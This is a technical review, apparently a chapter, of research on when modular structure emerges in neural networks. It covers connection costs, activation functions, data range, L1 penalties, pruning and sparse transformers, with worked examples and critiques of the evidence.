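The networks described so far had fixed weights throughout their lives. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks that also had to learn, and tested whether a connection cost would help them learn one skill without losing another. Each network was offered four kinds of food in summer and four others in winter. Half the foods in each season were poisonous, and the network had to learn which by eating them. Seasons lasted five days and alternated for three years.

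The summer and winter tasks were almost ideally independent. They had separate inputs, and knowing which summer foods were safe revealed nothing about the winter foods. But they shared the hidden units and a single output, which determined whether to eat. The connections evolved, including those of special units that could turn learning up or down elsewhere in the network. The connection cost was the number of connections.

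After 20,000 generations, the median score was 0.94 for networks evolved with a connection cost and 0.78 for those evolved without one. A network that ate everything would score 0.5. The networks with a connection cost learned more and forgot a smaller share of what they had learned, but the number of things they forgot was not significantly different.

The clearest evidence of interference comes from a control in which the researchers erased everything a network had learned at the end of each season:

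| | Memory kept | Memory erased each season |
|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Performance and connection cost | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Without a connection cost, networks did better when they forgot everything, because what they retained from one season interfered with the next. With a cost, memory became slightly useful, and erasing it removed the advantage the cost had given. The cost therefore seems to have helped by reducing interference between seasons, not by making the networks better learners in general.

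The evidence that modules were responsible is weaker. Median Q was only slightly higher with the connection cost (0.25) than without it (0.20), while the median number of connections fell from 82 to 35.5. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparseness itself may have reduced the forgetting. Their most visible module separated the signals for reward and punishment from the food inputs, rather than summer from winter. It appeared in 31% of runs with the cost and 4% without it. Networks with this division scored a median of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the rest.

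A high Q didn't help networks that lacked the units for controlling learning. With a connection cost, their median Q was 0.33, higher than in the main experiment, but they scored only 0.72.

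## Gradient descent: when units divide among tasks

Networks trained by gradient descent sometimes divide their units among tasks, even without a penalty on connections. In 2019 a team of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks, most of them taken from animal experiments, and found that the division depended mainly on the activation function.

### Twenty tasks in one network

Each network had 256 recurrent units. Two rings of input units gave the directions and strengths of stimuli, another input signalled when to respond, and one of 20 rule units switched on to specify the task. All the tasks shared one ring of output units for the response direction. Some tasks required a response towards a stimulus, some required a response away from it, and others involved comparing two stimuli or remembering one during a delay. Training mixed the tasks in random order.

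The team measured how much each unit's activity varied within each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. One typical network had about 15 clusters, which the team silenced one at a time. One cluster mainly served tasks that require a response away from the stimulus. Another served comparisons with and without a delay. Clusters tended to correspond to steps that several tasks share rather than to single tasks.

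Two of the tasks showed stimuli on both rings, but the network had to judge one ring and ignore the other. Most of the units involved fell into three groups. Silencing the first group destroyed performance on the first task but left the other decision tasks intact, and silencing the second group did the same for the second task, which is a double dissociation. Silencing the third group harmed all the decision tasks. The two task-specific groups inhibited each other, and each task's rule unit strongly inhibited the other task's group.

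The team then trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two types of recurrent network, two kinds of starting weights, four strengths of weight penalty, and four strengths of activity penalty. The activation function affected the number of clusters far more than the other factors did. The percentages below combine the two functions in each pair.

| Activation function | Lowest output | Highest output | Usual result |
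|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, softplus | 0 | No limit | More than five clusters (over 80% of networks) |
| Tanh, rectified tanh | −1 for tanh, 0 for rectified tanh | 1 | Two clusters, the fewest the method allowed (about 80%) |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because no network of the simpler recurrent type learned all 20 tasks with tanh or rectified tanh. The results for those functions come only from the other type, which has gates that control what it remembers.

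### Why the activation function matters

The team left the reason open, but one possible explanation is that ReLU and softplus never produce negative activity. In a linear network, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change its total squared activity, so a preference for low activity favors neither separate nor mixed units. If activity can't be negative, each unit needs a bias large enough to raise its lowest value to zero, and rotation changes how large those biases must be.

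Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Separate units can hold

h₁ = x₁ + 1 and h₂ = x₂ + 1

Each is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, so its average squared activity is 2 and the total is 4. Mixed units with weights of the same overall size hold

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 + √2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 + √2

Each unit now has an average squared activity of 3, for a total of 6. Without the biases, both totals would be 2. Keeping activity low therefore favours separate units only when activity can't be negative.

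Tanh is symmetric around zero, so its units don't need these biases. It is also nearly linear for small inputs, where rotating the hidden layer barely raises the loss. This fits the results of Saha and colleagues on two tasks, responding away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Measured by fractional task variance, 74% of units in the softplus network specialised in one of these tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. A rotation of the tanh network's hidden layer could still separate the tasks.

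ReLU and tanh units also differ in how they switch off. A large negative input holds a ReLU unit at zero, where it has no effect on later units, but holds a tanh unit near −1, which later units still receive as a constant signal. Rule inputs can therefore switch off one task's ReLU units more completely than tanh units while the network does another task.

Rectified tanh is a problem for both explanations. Its units can be silent and their activity can't be negative, but its networks rarely formed more than two clusters. Rectified tanh differs from ReLU mainly in having a ceiling, so the ceiling probably matters. The argument from low activity also depends on something keeping activity low, yet the penalty on activity had little effect on the number of clusters. Non-negative activity is probably only part of the explanation.

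### Independence is not the deciding condition

If training favours low activity and small weights, the data determine whether it also favours separate units. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear networks that must reproduce several variables exactly without negative activity. Earlier work had shown that the units separate when the variables are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the others. Dorrell and colleagues show that this condition is stricter than necessary, and that separation depends mainly on whether the variables can take their extreme values together.

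With two uncorrelated variables that average zero, the choice depends on the biases. Suppose a mixed unit needs a bias of b, while two separate units carrying the same signals need b₁ and b₂. Mixing uses less energy when

b² < b₁² + b₂²

If both signals can reach their lowest values at the same time, b must equal b₁ + b₂, and mixing is always less efficient. If they never do, b can be smaller than that sum, and mixing may be more efficient.

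The example with x₁ and x₂ shows why independence isn't the deciding condition. The four combinations of −1 and 1 are the corners of a square. In the second row of this table, the corners where x₁ and x₂ match occur four times as often as the others. In the last row, each data point has one variable at 0 and the other at −1 or 1, so the data lie at the midpoints of the square's sides.

| Combinations in the data | Correlation | Independent? | Activity, separate | Activity, mixed |
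|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners, equally common | 0 | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| Corners, mostly matching | 0.6 | No | 4 | 6 |
| Midpoints, equally common | 0 | No | 3 | 2 |

Making the variables strongly correlated doesn't change the cost of either solution. Removing the corners makes mixing cheaper, even though the correlation is zero.

The exact criterion uses a matrix F. After subtracting each variable's average, and flipping its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest, F has the squared lowest values on its diagonal and the negative covariances elsewhere. When F defines an ellipse, the best solution has separate units if and only if that ellipse,

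yᵀF⁻¹y = 1,

lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every point. In the first and last rows of the table, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square contains this circle, but the diamond formed by the midpoints doesn't. Starting with a filled square, one could trim all four corners equally until the distance from the centre to each cut fell from 1.41 to 1. Separate units would remain the best solution up to that point.

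A single data point can therefore decide the outcome, and Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this by removing one. Rare combinations matter this much because the theory requires perfect accuracy. If a network can give up a little accuracy to save energy, extremely rare combinations do not affect the outcome.

The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, each image had a single bright pixel, and a network had to report which of nine regions it was in and which of nine places within that region. Hidden units specialised in one of the two answers when the network had ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, but not without these constraints. Leaving out corner combinations, such as the lowest region number with the lowest place number, made the units increasingly mixed. Leaving out the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more drastically. Correlating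 the answers while keeping every combination possible also caused less mixing than removing the corners did.

Another experiment trained recurrent networks to report their own position in a room and their displacement from a reward. The units for the two tasks stayed separate as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and became mixed only when every room had its reward in one of two fixed places.

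Two tasks that share no computation can therefore still end up in the same units if the training data never combine their extreme values. Separate units can also look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit tracked a single object. An observer who knew about only two of the objects would wrongly conclude that the third object's units mixed the other two.

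### Low-dimensional inputs

Dorrell and colleagues mostly studied networks that report several things at once. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied networks that instead need to switch between rules. One of their examples is choosing fruit to eat now or later in the week. In a simplified version, a shopper wants a ripe banana for today and an unripe one for tomorrow.

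Let r be 1 for ripe and −1 for unripe, and let c be 1 for today and −1 for tomorrow. The shopper should take the banana when r and c match. No weighted sum of r and c can separate the matching cases from the others, but two hidden ReLU units make it possible:

h₁ = ReLU(r + c − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(−r − c − 1)

The first hidden unit is active only for ripe bananas today and the second only for unripe bananas tomorrow, so each works in only one context. The network should take the banana if either unit is active. But if the network had a separate input unit for each of the four combinations of ripeness and day, the output could add the two correct ones, and the hidden units would not need to divide between the contexts.

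Johnston and Fusi's inputs had nine features with two values each. Three mattered for the answers, four were irrelevant and two marked the context. In the low-dimensional version, each feature had its own direction in the input. In the high-dimensional version, each of the 256 combinations of feature values that could occur had its own direction. Johnston and Fusi also tested blends of the two versions. The networks had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units and learned up to 20 tasks. Each task used a random yes-or-no rule about the three relevant features, with a different rule in each of two contexts.

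| Inputs | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Separate units for each context | Separate units for each context |
| High-dimensional | No modules | Shared units, but separate subspaces for each context |

The number of tasks matters because a single task often allows several ways to divide the work. In the banana example, one could equally say that h₁ handles ripe bananas and h₂ unripe ones. Dividing by context works for every task, but each added task rules out some of the alternatives. Johnston and Fusi estimate how many alternatives remain, assuming that each rule depends on one feature. With three relevant features, each alternative has a two-thirds chance of working for each task, so the expected number left after T tasks is 3 × (2/3)ᵀ. This is 2 after one task and about 0.05 after ten.

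With high-dimensional inputs, the network can solve every task without dividing the work. Separate subspaces still form because the correct answers have a simpler structure than the inputs, and the hidden layer increasingly takes on that structure as tasks are added.

When inputs blend a low-dimensional part with a high-dimensional part, learning speed seems to determine whether separate units form. Johnston and Fusi trained networks on each part alone to see how quickly they learned from it. In networks trained on the full blend, separate units began to disappear at about the point where the high-dimensional part became faster to learn from. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from that part, so separate units persisted in more heavily blended inputs.

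Each of these modules belongs to a context, and all the tasks in that context can share it. The results therefore apply more directly to tasks that alternate than to tasks a network performs at the same time. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) extends the conclusion to complex behaviour more generally, but still only for low-dimensional inputs.

The bright-pixel experiment seems to contradict this. Each of its 81 combinations of region and place had its own pixel, so the input was as high-dimensional as possible, but the hidden units still separated. The training probably explains the difference. Dorrell and colleagues penalised activity and weights, and their units didn't separate without those constraints, whereas Johnston and Fusi describe no such penalty. A preference for low activity can give units a reason to separate tasks even when the inputs are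 high-dimensional.

### Two halves with adjustable links

In these experiments, any modules had to form within an undivided hidden layer. Béna and Goodman instead divided the network in two from the start and tested whether the halves would take on different functions. Each half was a densely connected recurrent network, with an adjustable number of connections between the two. In the basic version of the two-digit task, each half had 25 units and saw one digit, so the halves needed to exchange only whether each digit was odd or even.

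Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- Probing trained a new network to read each digit from the activity of one half.
- Ablation trained a network to read the digits from both halves, then silenced one half and measured the loss of accuracy.
- Correlation measured how similar a half's activity stayed when only one digit changed.

Probing can mislead if the probe is too powerful. In their earlier experiments, Béna and Goodman found that a retrained output layer could identify the digits very well even when the recurrent weights were random. They therefore passed each half's activity through a five-unit bottleneck and retrained only the connections after it. They also learned masks that kept 5% of the network's weights for recognising a given digit, and counted how many of those weights lay in each half.

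They turned each measure into a score:

specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

If a probe identified a half's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, the score would be 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

As in the earlier experiments, specialisation stayed weak until there were very few connections between the halves. With 25 units in each half, even a Q of 0.4 allows about 69 connections in each direction, far more than the task needs. Specialisation also depended on the inputs and the available resources.

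When each half received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of links between the halves, since information about the other digit could arrive only through those links. When both halves received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended most on the size of the halves. They began to specialise when a half became too small to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation was also stronger when both halves fed one output layer than when each had its own and the more confident half's answer was used. With separate output layers, one half often supplied most of the answers, so it had to recognise both digits.

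The halves also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, and more when they recognised letters from two different sets. The effect of matching digits seems to conflict with Dorrell and colleagues' finding that correlation alone does little if every combination remains possible. Part of the conflict may come from the different measures used. If the digits match 80% of the time, and a half has perfect information about its own digit and no other information, a probe trained and tested on such pairs could still identify the other digit 80% of the time by guessing that it matches. The score would then be only 0.2/1.8 = 0.11, despite perfect separation. Dorrell and colleagues avoid this by measuring what a unit reveals about one variable when the others are already known.

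Specialisation can also change while a network processes a single pair of images, so measuring it only at the final step would miss this. When a network's two halves were densely linked, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling because each step brought more information worth exchanging. When only one digit was visible, both halves specialised in that digit.

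### More tasks than the units can hold

In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) also found that a shortage of units made a difference. They trained recurrent networks on some or all of the same 20 cognitive tasks. Training on more tasks raised Q in networks with 25 or 16 units, but the number of tasks had no clear effect in networks with 64 or 32. Wu and Gu suggest that modules let a small network reuse its limited circuits efficiently.

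That explanation goes beyond the evidence, because the smallest networks also had trouble learning the tasks, and Q rose as performance fell. A higher Q doesn't show that any group of units served a particular task. A shortage of units also doesn't always separate tasks. With an efficient learning rule, Bullinaria's evolved networks shared their hidden units between tasks even when they had only nine.

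Wu and Gu also trained networks of 84 units that started with no connections among these units and gained 10 after every 500 batches of examples, until they had 800. These growing networks had a higher Q than networks that had 800 connections from the start, whether the connections were random, favoured short distances or combined both rules. One possible reason is that the growing networks' weights were more uneven, because the first connections trained for about 40,000 batches and the last for hardly any. Uneven weights could raise Q on their own, whatever the tasks.

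*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compares networks trained on one task, on several tasks together, and on several tasks introduced step by step. Networks trained on several tasks became more modular than those trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks trained step by step were the most modular, and they still performed well after their connections were selectively pruned.

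The 2019 team got a different result when its networks learned tasks in sequence. To prevent forgetting, the team used a method that limits changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. For the two tasks that required ignoring one ring of stimuli, most units took part in both, and only small groups were devoted to one or the other. Without this protection, the networks had clear groups of units devoted to each task. Protected weights can't change freely, so the network has to fit a new task around what is already there.

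The two results may be compatible, because the step-by-step comparison concerns the network's connections, while the 2019 analysis measured which tasks changed each unit's activity. Modular wiring can coexist with mixed activity, as it did in Béna and Goodman's halves. The methods used to prevent forgetting may also have differed.

### When built-in modules help

Whether modules form is a separate question from whether they help. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network of 50 tanh units with one divided into two modules of 25. In the divided network, each module received the inputs for one task and had no connections to the other module, but both fed the same outputs.

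The networks first learned where six plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter. The angle between the summer and winter positions was the same for all six. The networks then learned six new plants, for which this angle was the same as before, slightly different or very different, and finally returned to the original six. Interference was how far their answers for the original plants had shifted towards the new angle.

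Korte and colleagues also multiplied all the starting weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. With large starting weights, training changes the hidden activity relatively little, and the activity stays high-dimensional. With small ones, training reshapes the activity into fewer dimensions. They measured dimensionality by counting the directions needed to account for 99% of the activity's variance.

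The divided network had little interference at any setting. The undivided network did about as well when its starting weights were large. When they were small, learning the new plants disrupted what it had learned about the original six, most of all when the two angles were very different. Modules therefore helped most when dissimilar tasks had to share a few dimensions of activity.

This resembles Johnston and Fusi's result, but "low-dimensional" means something different in each study. Johnston and Fusi varied the inputs, whereas Korte and colleagues gave every stimulus its own input unit and changed the dimensionality of the hidden activity. Korte and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the starting weights changes how training proceeds, so dimensionality may not be the only cause. Because they built the modules in, their results don't show that gradient descent would form modules in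 the conditions where modules help most.

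## Penalties on connections: fewer and shorter links

Korte and colleagues built in their modules, but a penalty on connections can make modules form during training, much as a similar penalty did in simulated evolution. In gradient descent, the penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows with the size of the weights. The two usual choices are L1, which penalizes the weights' absolute values, and L2, which penalizes their squares. They affect the separation of tasks very differently.

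### Why L1 produces zeros and L2 doesn't

Suppose a task's loss is (w − a)², so the weight w would settle at a without a penalty. An L1 penalty of 0.2|w| adds a slope of 0.2 that pushes the weight towards zero, however small the weight is. The weight therefore settles 0.1 closer to zero than a, or at exactly zero if a is within 0.1 of zero. An L2 penalty of 0.2w² adds a slope of 0.4w, which shrinks with the weight. The weight then settles at a/1.2, which is zero only if a is zero.

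| Weight without a penalty | With L1 | With L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

This difference matters in the small linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs. The separate solution has four weights of 1 and four of 0. The mixed solution, whose hidden units hold the sum and the difference of the inputs, has no zeros, and when both layers are equally strong, all eight of its weights have a magnitude of 0.71. The L2 penalty is the same for both solutions, but the absolute values add up to 4 in the separate solution and 5.66 in the mixed one. The lowest possible L1 total is 4, and only solutions with one hidden unit per task reach it. Rotating the separate solution by only 10° raises the total to 4.63.

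L2 can even favour sharing. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, show that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, L2 encourages each unit to contribute to every output instead of each output having its own group of units. For a unit with input weights of a fixed size, the L2 penalty amounts to the length of its vector of output weights. If a unit already has an output weight of 1 for task 1, giving it a weight of 0.1 for task 2 raises that length from 1 to 1.005. A new unit with only a weight of 0.1 for task 2 would add 0.1, which is 20 times as much. Sharing a unit only helps if it computes something task 2 can use, so this pressure should be weaker when the tasks have separate inputs.

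### Five rules in one network

Shi and colleagues compared these penalties in their network that computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each input number had seven bits, and the network had to output the last seven bits of each answer. For example, for 100 + 50 = 150, the correct output is 22 in binary.

To find out which weights each rule used, the researchers silenced the network's 194,700 weights one at a time and measured the average squared change in each rule's output. For each rule, they selected the top quarter of the weights in every layer, leaving out any whose effect was practically zero. They then silenced all the other weights at once and tested the resulting sub-network on all five rules.

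Without a penalty, these sub-networks were large and computed their own rule imperfectly. With an L1 penalty of 5 (a coefficient of 1 in the training loss), they were much smaller and nearly as accurate on their own rule as the full network, while their accuracy on the other rules fell. The smallest sub-network for a(a + b) had about 1.1% of the weights. Accuracy is the share of correct bits, so guessing scores about 50%.

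Shi and colleagues summarise the separation in a score, M. They first divide each weight's effect on a rule by the average squared size of that rule's output, because some rules have larger outputs than others. An effect counts only if the weight was selected for that rule. If pᵣ is the share of a weight's total effect that falls on rule r, the weight's concentration is

z = (Σᵣ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

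A weight that affects one rule has a z of 1, one that affects two rules equally has 0.375, and one that affects all five equally has 0. M is the average of z over the selected weights, with more influential weights counting for more.

With a penalty of 5, the median M in the deepest block of weights between hidden layers rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. A weight with 95% of its effect on one rule and 5% on another would score about 0.883. The final median was 0.481 with a penalty of 1 and 0.277 with no penalty. Doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 did not raise it further (0.874). These figures come from a faster, slope-based estimate of the ablation scores.

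The first block stayed mostly shared at every penalty, even though each of its weights was penalized about 21 times as heavily as a weight in the later blocks, because the penalty averages the weights within each block and the first block has far fewer of them. It probably stayed shared because all five rules use the same 14 input bits, so features computed early are useful to several rules.

A weakness of M is that chance alone can produce a high score. If each rule selected a quarter of the weights at random, and all the selected weights mattered equally, M would be about 0.51. The score of 0.277 without a penalty suggests that the rules shared more weights than chance would predict. But a strong penalty leaves fewer weights to select, and smaller random selections overlap less, so some of the rise to 0.883 could come from sparseness alone. The tests with sub-networks are better evidence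 of separation because they measure what each group of weights can do.

L2 did much worse than L1 at the same coefficient. Its sub-networks were larger and less accurate on their own rules, and M was lower in the deeper blocks. A penalty on the square roots of the weights, which also produces zeros, did about as well as L1. Using the same coefficient for L1 and L2 is slightly unfair to L2, because squaring a weight below 1 makes it smaller, which weakens the penalty. But a stronger L2 penalty still wouldn't produce zeros.

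The same approach found selective sub-networks when the five rules were logical operations, when the numbers came from pictures of handwritten digits, and when the network was a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models.

### Putting the parts back together

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the extracted parts still worked in a new arrangement. They computed a(a + b) in two ways without any retraining:

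- The addition sub-network computed a + b, and the multiplication sub-network multiplied the result by a.
- The squaring and multiplication sub-networks computed a² and ab, and the addition sub-network added them.

At penalties of 5 and 10, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network on that rule. This shows that each sub-network can work alone, but not that the sub-networks are separate. Each ran as its own copy, so two of them could contain the same weights without interfering with each other. Recombination also worked for networks trained without a penalty, whose sub-networks were much larger.

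The main limit is that the five rules share inputs and steps, so they aren't independent as a set. In another experiment, making one rule count five times as much in the loss also changed performance on the others. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved all five rules on average. Emphasising a² or b² improved that rule and harmed the others, and emphasising a + b made all five worse. The results therefore show that L1 can concentrate related tasks in different weights, but they are only indirect evidence about tasks with nothing in common.

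### Charging for distance

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) tested a more clearly independent pair of outputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which have no inputs or steps in common. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position and multiplies each weight's L1 penalty by the length of its connection. In this experiment, a connection to the unit directly opposite in the next layer had a length of 0.1, and one that also crossed half the layer's width had a length of 1.1. The penalty on a weight of the same size was therefore 11 times as large on the longer connection.

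Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but can't move the units at its ends, so the program occasionally swaps pairs of units within a layer, along with all their weights, if this lowers the total loss. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

The network split into two parallel modules, one for each formula, and its error rose modestly, from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On a different problem, L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network that was not modular, while L1 with distances and swaps gave two parallel modules. The two outputs were x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. Each output needs both products, so if each module computes one product, as seems likely, removing either module would spoil both outputs. Modules that are obvious in a wiring diagram can therefore correspond to steps that tasks share.

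In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network of 400 units on a square grid, using the 20 cognitive tasks from the 2019 study. They grouped the units as in that study. With the distance penalty, units in the same group were neighbours far more than in 10,000 random rearrangements of the important units. With plain L1 or no penalty, the positions looked random.

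That contrast is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because a unit's position has no effect in an ordinary fully connected layer, so nothing brings similar units together. The experiment shows that penalizing distance puts groups of similar units in the same place, but not that it creates the groups. The researchers also didn't silence the groups to see which tasks failed. Compared with plain L1, the distance penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparseness when the units were on a grid, and a similar one when they were in a line.

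### Modules that steer in different directions

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) tested what their modules do. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program moved around a small grid. In one task it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and in another it had to reach the correct one of two keys. A third version added another dimension to the obstacle task.

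One penalty replaces each weight's L1 term with log(1 + L1 term). Under L1, two weights of 0.5 are penalized as much as one weight of 1. Under the logarithm, ignoring distance, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.69, which favors a single connection. At the same success rate, this penalty produced better-isolated modules than L1.

As the penalty increased, the networks divided into one module for each axis of movement. An automatic method found the modules by combining the wiring with the correlations between units' activity. The researchers disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. In one three-dimensional network, this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In one key network, disabling the vertical module reduced up and down moves by 95%. The separation was weaker in a less heavily penalised key network, where disabling one module reduced vertical moves by 91% but disabling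 the other reduced horizontal moves by only 42%.

Modules still formed when Soligo and colleagues removed distance from the penalty. The modules were less isolated, but this difference shrank as the penalty got stronger. The researchers suggest that a strong enough penalty separates pathways regardless of where the units are. Distance had a larger effect on whether the modules in the wiring matched groups of units with correlated activity.

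### Removing connections outright

Another approach is to train a network normally, delete its weakest connections, retrain it, and repeat as long as the network stays accurate. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) used this method in *Neural Sculpting* to recover structure they had built into the tasks.

One experiment used a network with four inputs and four outputs, where two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and the other two only on the rest. The influence of an input on an output was measured by multiplying the magnitudes of the weights along each path between them and adding up the products. After ordinary training with a small L2 penalty, paths within each half were reliably stronger than paths between the halves in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three. This measure ignores signs, so it can't detect paths that cancel each other out, and some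 of the deeper networks may have been less mixed than they looked. Pruning connections made the two halves visible in the deeper networks too.

In the most relevant test, a network saw images of two handwritten digits and had to name both, with separate outputs for each. Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials with different widths, depths and random starting weights, and kept pruning connections as long as accuracy stayed at 99%. In 33 trials, the network split into two completely separable modules. This is some of the strongest evidence that removing connections separates independent tasks, because damage to one module can't affect the other if no connection joins them. The separation also barely reduced accuracy, since they rejected any network that fell below the threshold.

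Similar methods work in larger networks but require more computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then found the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. A model could still do a task when everything outside the task's circuit was silenced, but did much worse when the circuit itself was silenced.

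Small circuits can still overlap. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used only 9 of them. The other 32 may well serve other tasks. For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser made it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

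### When a penalty destroys useful sharing

A penalty on connections doesn't always discourage sharing. If two outputs both need x₁, the L1 total can be as low as 2.83 when one linear hidden unit supplies both, compared with 4 when each output has its own unit. Liu, Gan and Tegmark also found sharing in a network trained to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Only three units remained active in its second hidden layer, one for each square, and the outputs reused them. In the key task of Soligo and colleagues, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key at every penalty tested.

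*How much* two tasks have in common determines whether a penalty should reward sharing. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, worked out the break-even point for two linear regression problems, each of which depends on a few of many possible features. They compared L1 with a penalty that charges only for the larger of the two problems' weights on each feature, so the second problem can use that feature at no extra cost. If the problems share a fraction α of their relevant features, the number of examples this penalty needs to find the right features, relative to L1, is about

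(4 − 3α) / 2

Learning with a penalty that rewards sharing takes half as many examples as L1 when the tasks overlap completely, but twice as many when they don't overlap at all. The two penalties require the same number when the overlap, α, is 2/3, so rewarding sharing helps only when the overlap is fairly large. This result is exact only for linear problems with random data, but it shows why L1 suits independent tasks.

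Experiments on neural networks support the same conclusion. *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks* (2019) describes a small language network trained on two loosely related tasks, finding names in a sentence and giving each word's position. The network scored 71.05 on names when trained on that task alone, but 61.62 when the two tasks shared the whole hidden layer. When each task had a sparse sub-network that could partly overlap with the other's, the score was 71.46. Both arrangements slightly improved performance on the position task.

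A penalty can also improve a network whose tasks still share layers. In *Less is More* (2023), networks trained on several image tasks at once did worse than networks trained on one, but a penalty that removed whole groups of weights from the shared layers significantly improved performance on every task. The penalty removed each group for all the tasks together, so it eliminated weights that no task needed much and did not divide the remaining weights among the tasks.

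The order of pruning also matters. Patil and colleagues built a task in which all 16 outputs depended on the same three intermediate results, each of which needed all four inputs. Pruning connections alone failed to find those three shared units. They attribute this to the first rounds of pruning, which take some connections from every unit and leave no unit with enough inputs to compute a reusable result. When they removed whole units first and connections afterwards, the shared units appeared.

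Soligo and colleagues provide the clearest example of a penalty that removes too much. By the time separate modules emerged, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% in the obstacle task and 12.5% in its three-dimensional version, but by only 0.8% in the key task. One likely reason is that avoiding obstacles requires both coordinates. An obstacle to the right blocks a move only if it's in the same row, so a horizontal module that receives no vertical information can't determine whether the move is blocked. As the penalty increased further, the networks used information about the obstacles less and less, until they relied only on the position of the goal. Beyond a certain point, their performance collapsed.

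## Shared components: how common parts blur the boundaries

Independent tasks trained in one network usually share some of its parts. How much a shared part blurs the boundary between modules depends on where it sits in the network and whether two tasks need it for different things at the same time.

### Where tasks share

| Shared part | How one task can disturb the other | What can still be separate |
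|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Only if the tasks need different input values at the same time | Everything after the inputs |
| Early features | Learning one task changes a feature that the other relies on | Later layers |
| An intermediate step | An error in the step spoils both answers | The steps before and after it |
| Outputs | Both tasks push the same units towards different answers | The hidden layers |
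| A whole hidden layer | Both while learning and while running | Directions in the layer, but often not its units |

Sharing early features gives the network a common trunk with a branch for each task. The network of Shi and colleagues had roughly this form after training with a strong L1 penalty, since its five rules shared most of the first block of weights but used separate weights deeper in the network. In an ablation test, removing one branch at a time produces a double dissociation, while removing parts of the trunk harms every task.

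When one task uses another's result as an intermediate step, the damage from removing units is asymmetric. Suppose the two tasks are a + b and a(a + b), and one group of units computes the sum while another multiplies it by a. Removing the adding units destroys both tasks, but removing the multiplying units destroys only a(a + b). The double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues would be zero here, even though no unit both adds and multiplies. A low index is therefore good evidence of entanglement only when neither task builds on the other.

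When tasks share an output, something must determine which task controls it. The foraging networks of Ellefsen and colleagues had one output for both summer and winter foods, which worked because only one season's foods appeared at a time. The hidden units for the two seasons could still have been completely separate.

### One unit in two groups

Sharing can also make a network look less modular than it is. Two separate triangles have a Q of 0.5. If the triangles share one unit, the network has five units and six links, and the best division puts the shared unit with one triangle and leaves the other two units as a pair. The triangle has three of the six links and 8 of the 12 link ends, and the pair has one link and 4 ends:

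Q = (3/6 − (8/12)²) + (1/6 − (4/12)²) = 0.11

This is far below the 0.357 for two triangles joined by an extra link, even though every link still belongs to exactly one triangle. Q falls so far because each unit can be assigned to only one group, so two links of the broken triangle count as links between groups.

The two triangles exaggerate the effect because they are so small. If two fully connected groups of ten units share one unit, the best Q is 0.395, because only 18 of the 90 links touch the shared unit, compared with four of six in the triangles.

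The wiring alone can't show whether the boundary is really blurred, because Q is 0.11 whether the shared unit is an input or a hidden unit. If it is an input that both tasks use, silencing the two private units of either triangle would harm only that triangle's task. The tasks are then separate apart from the input, and the low Q is an artefact. If it is a hidden unit that carries a mixture of both tasks' signals, retraining one task could change that mixture and harm the other task, so the boundary is really blurred.

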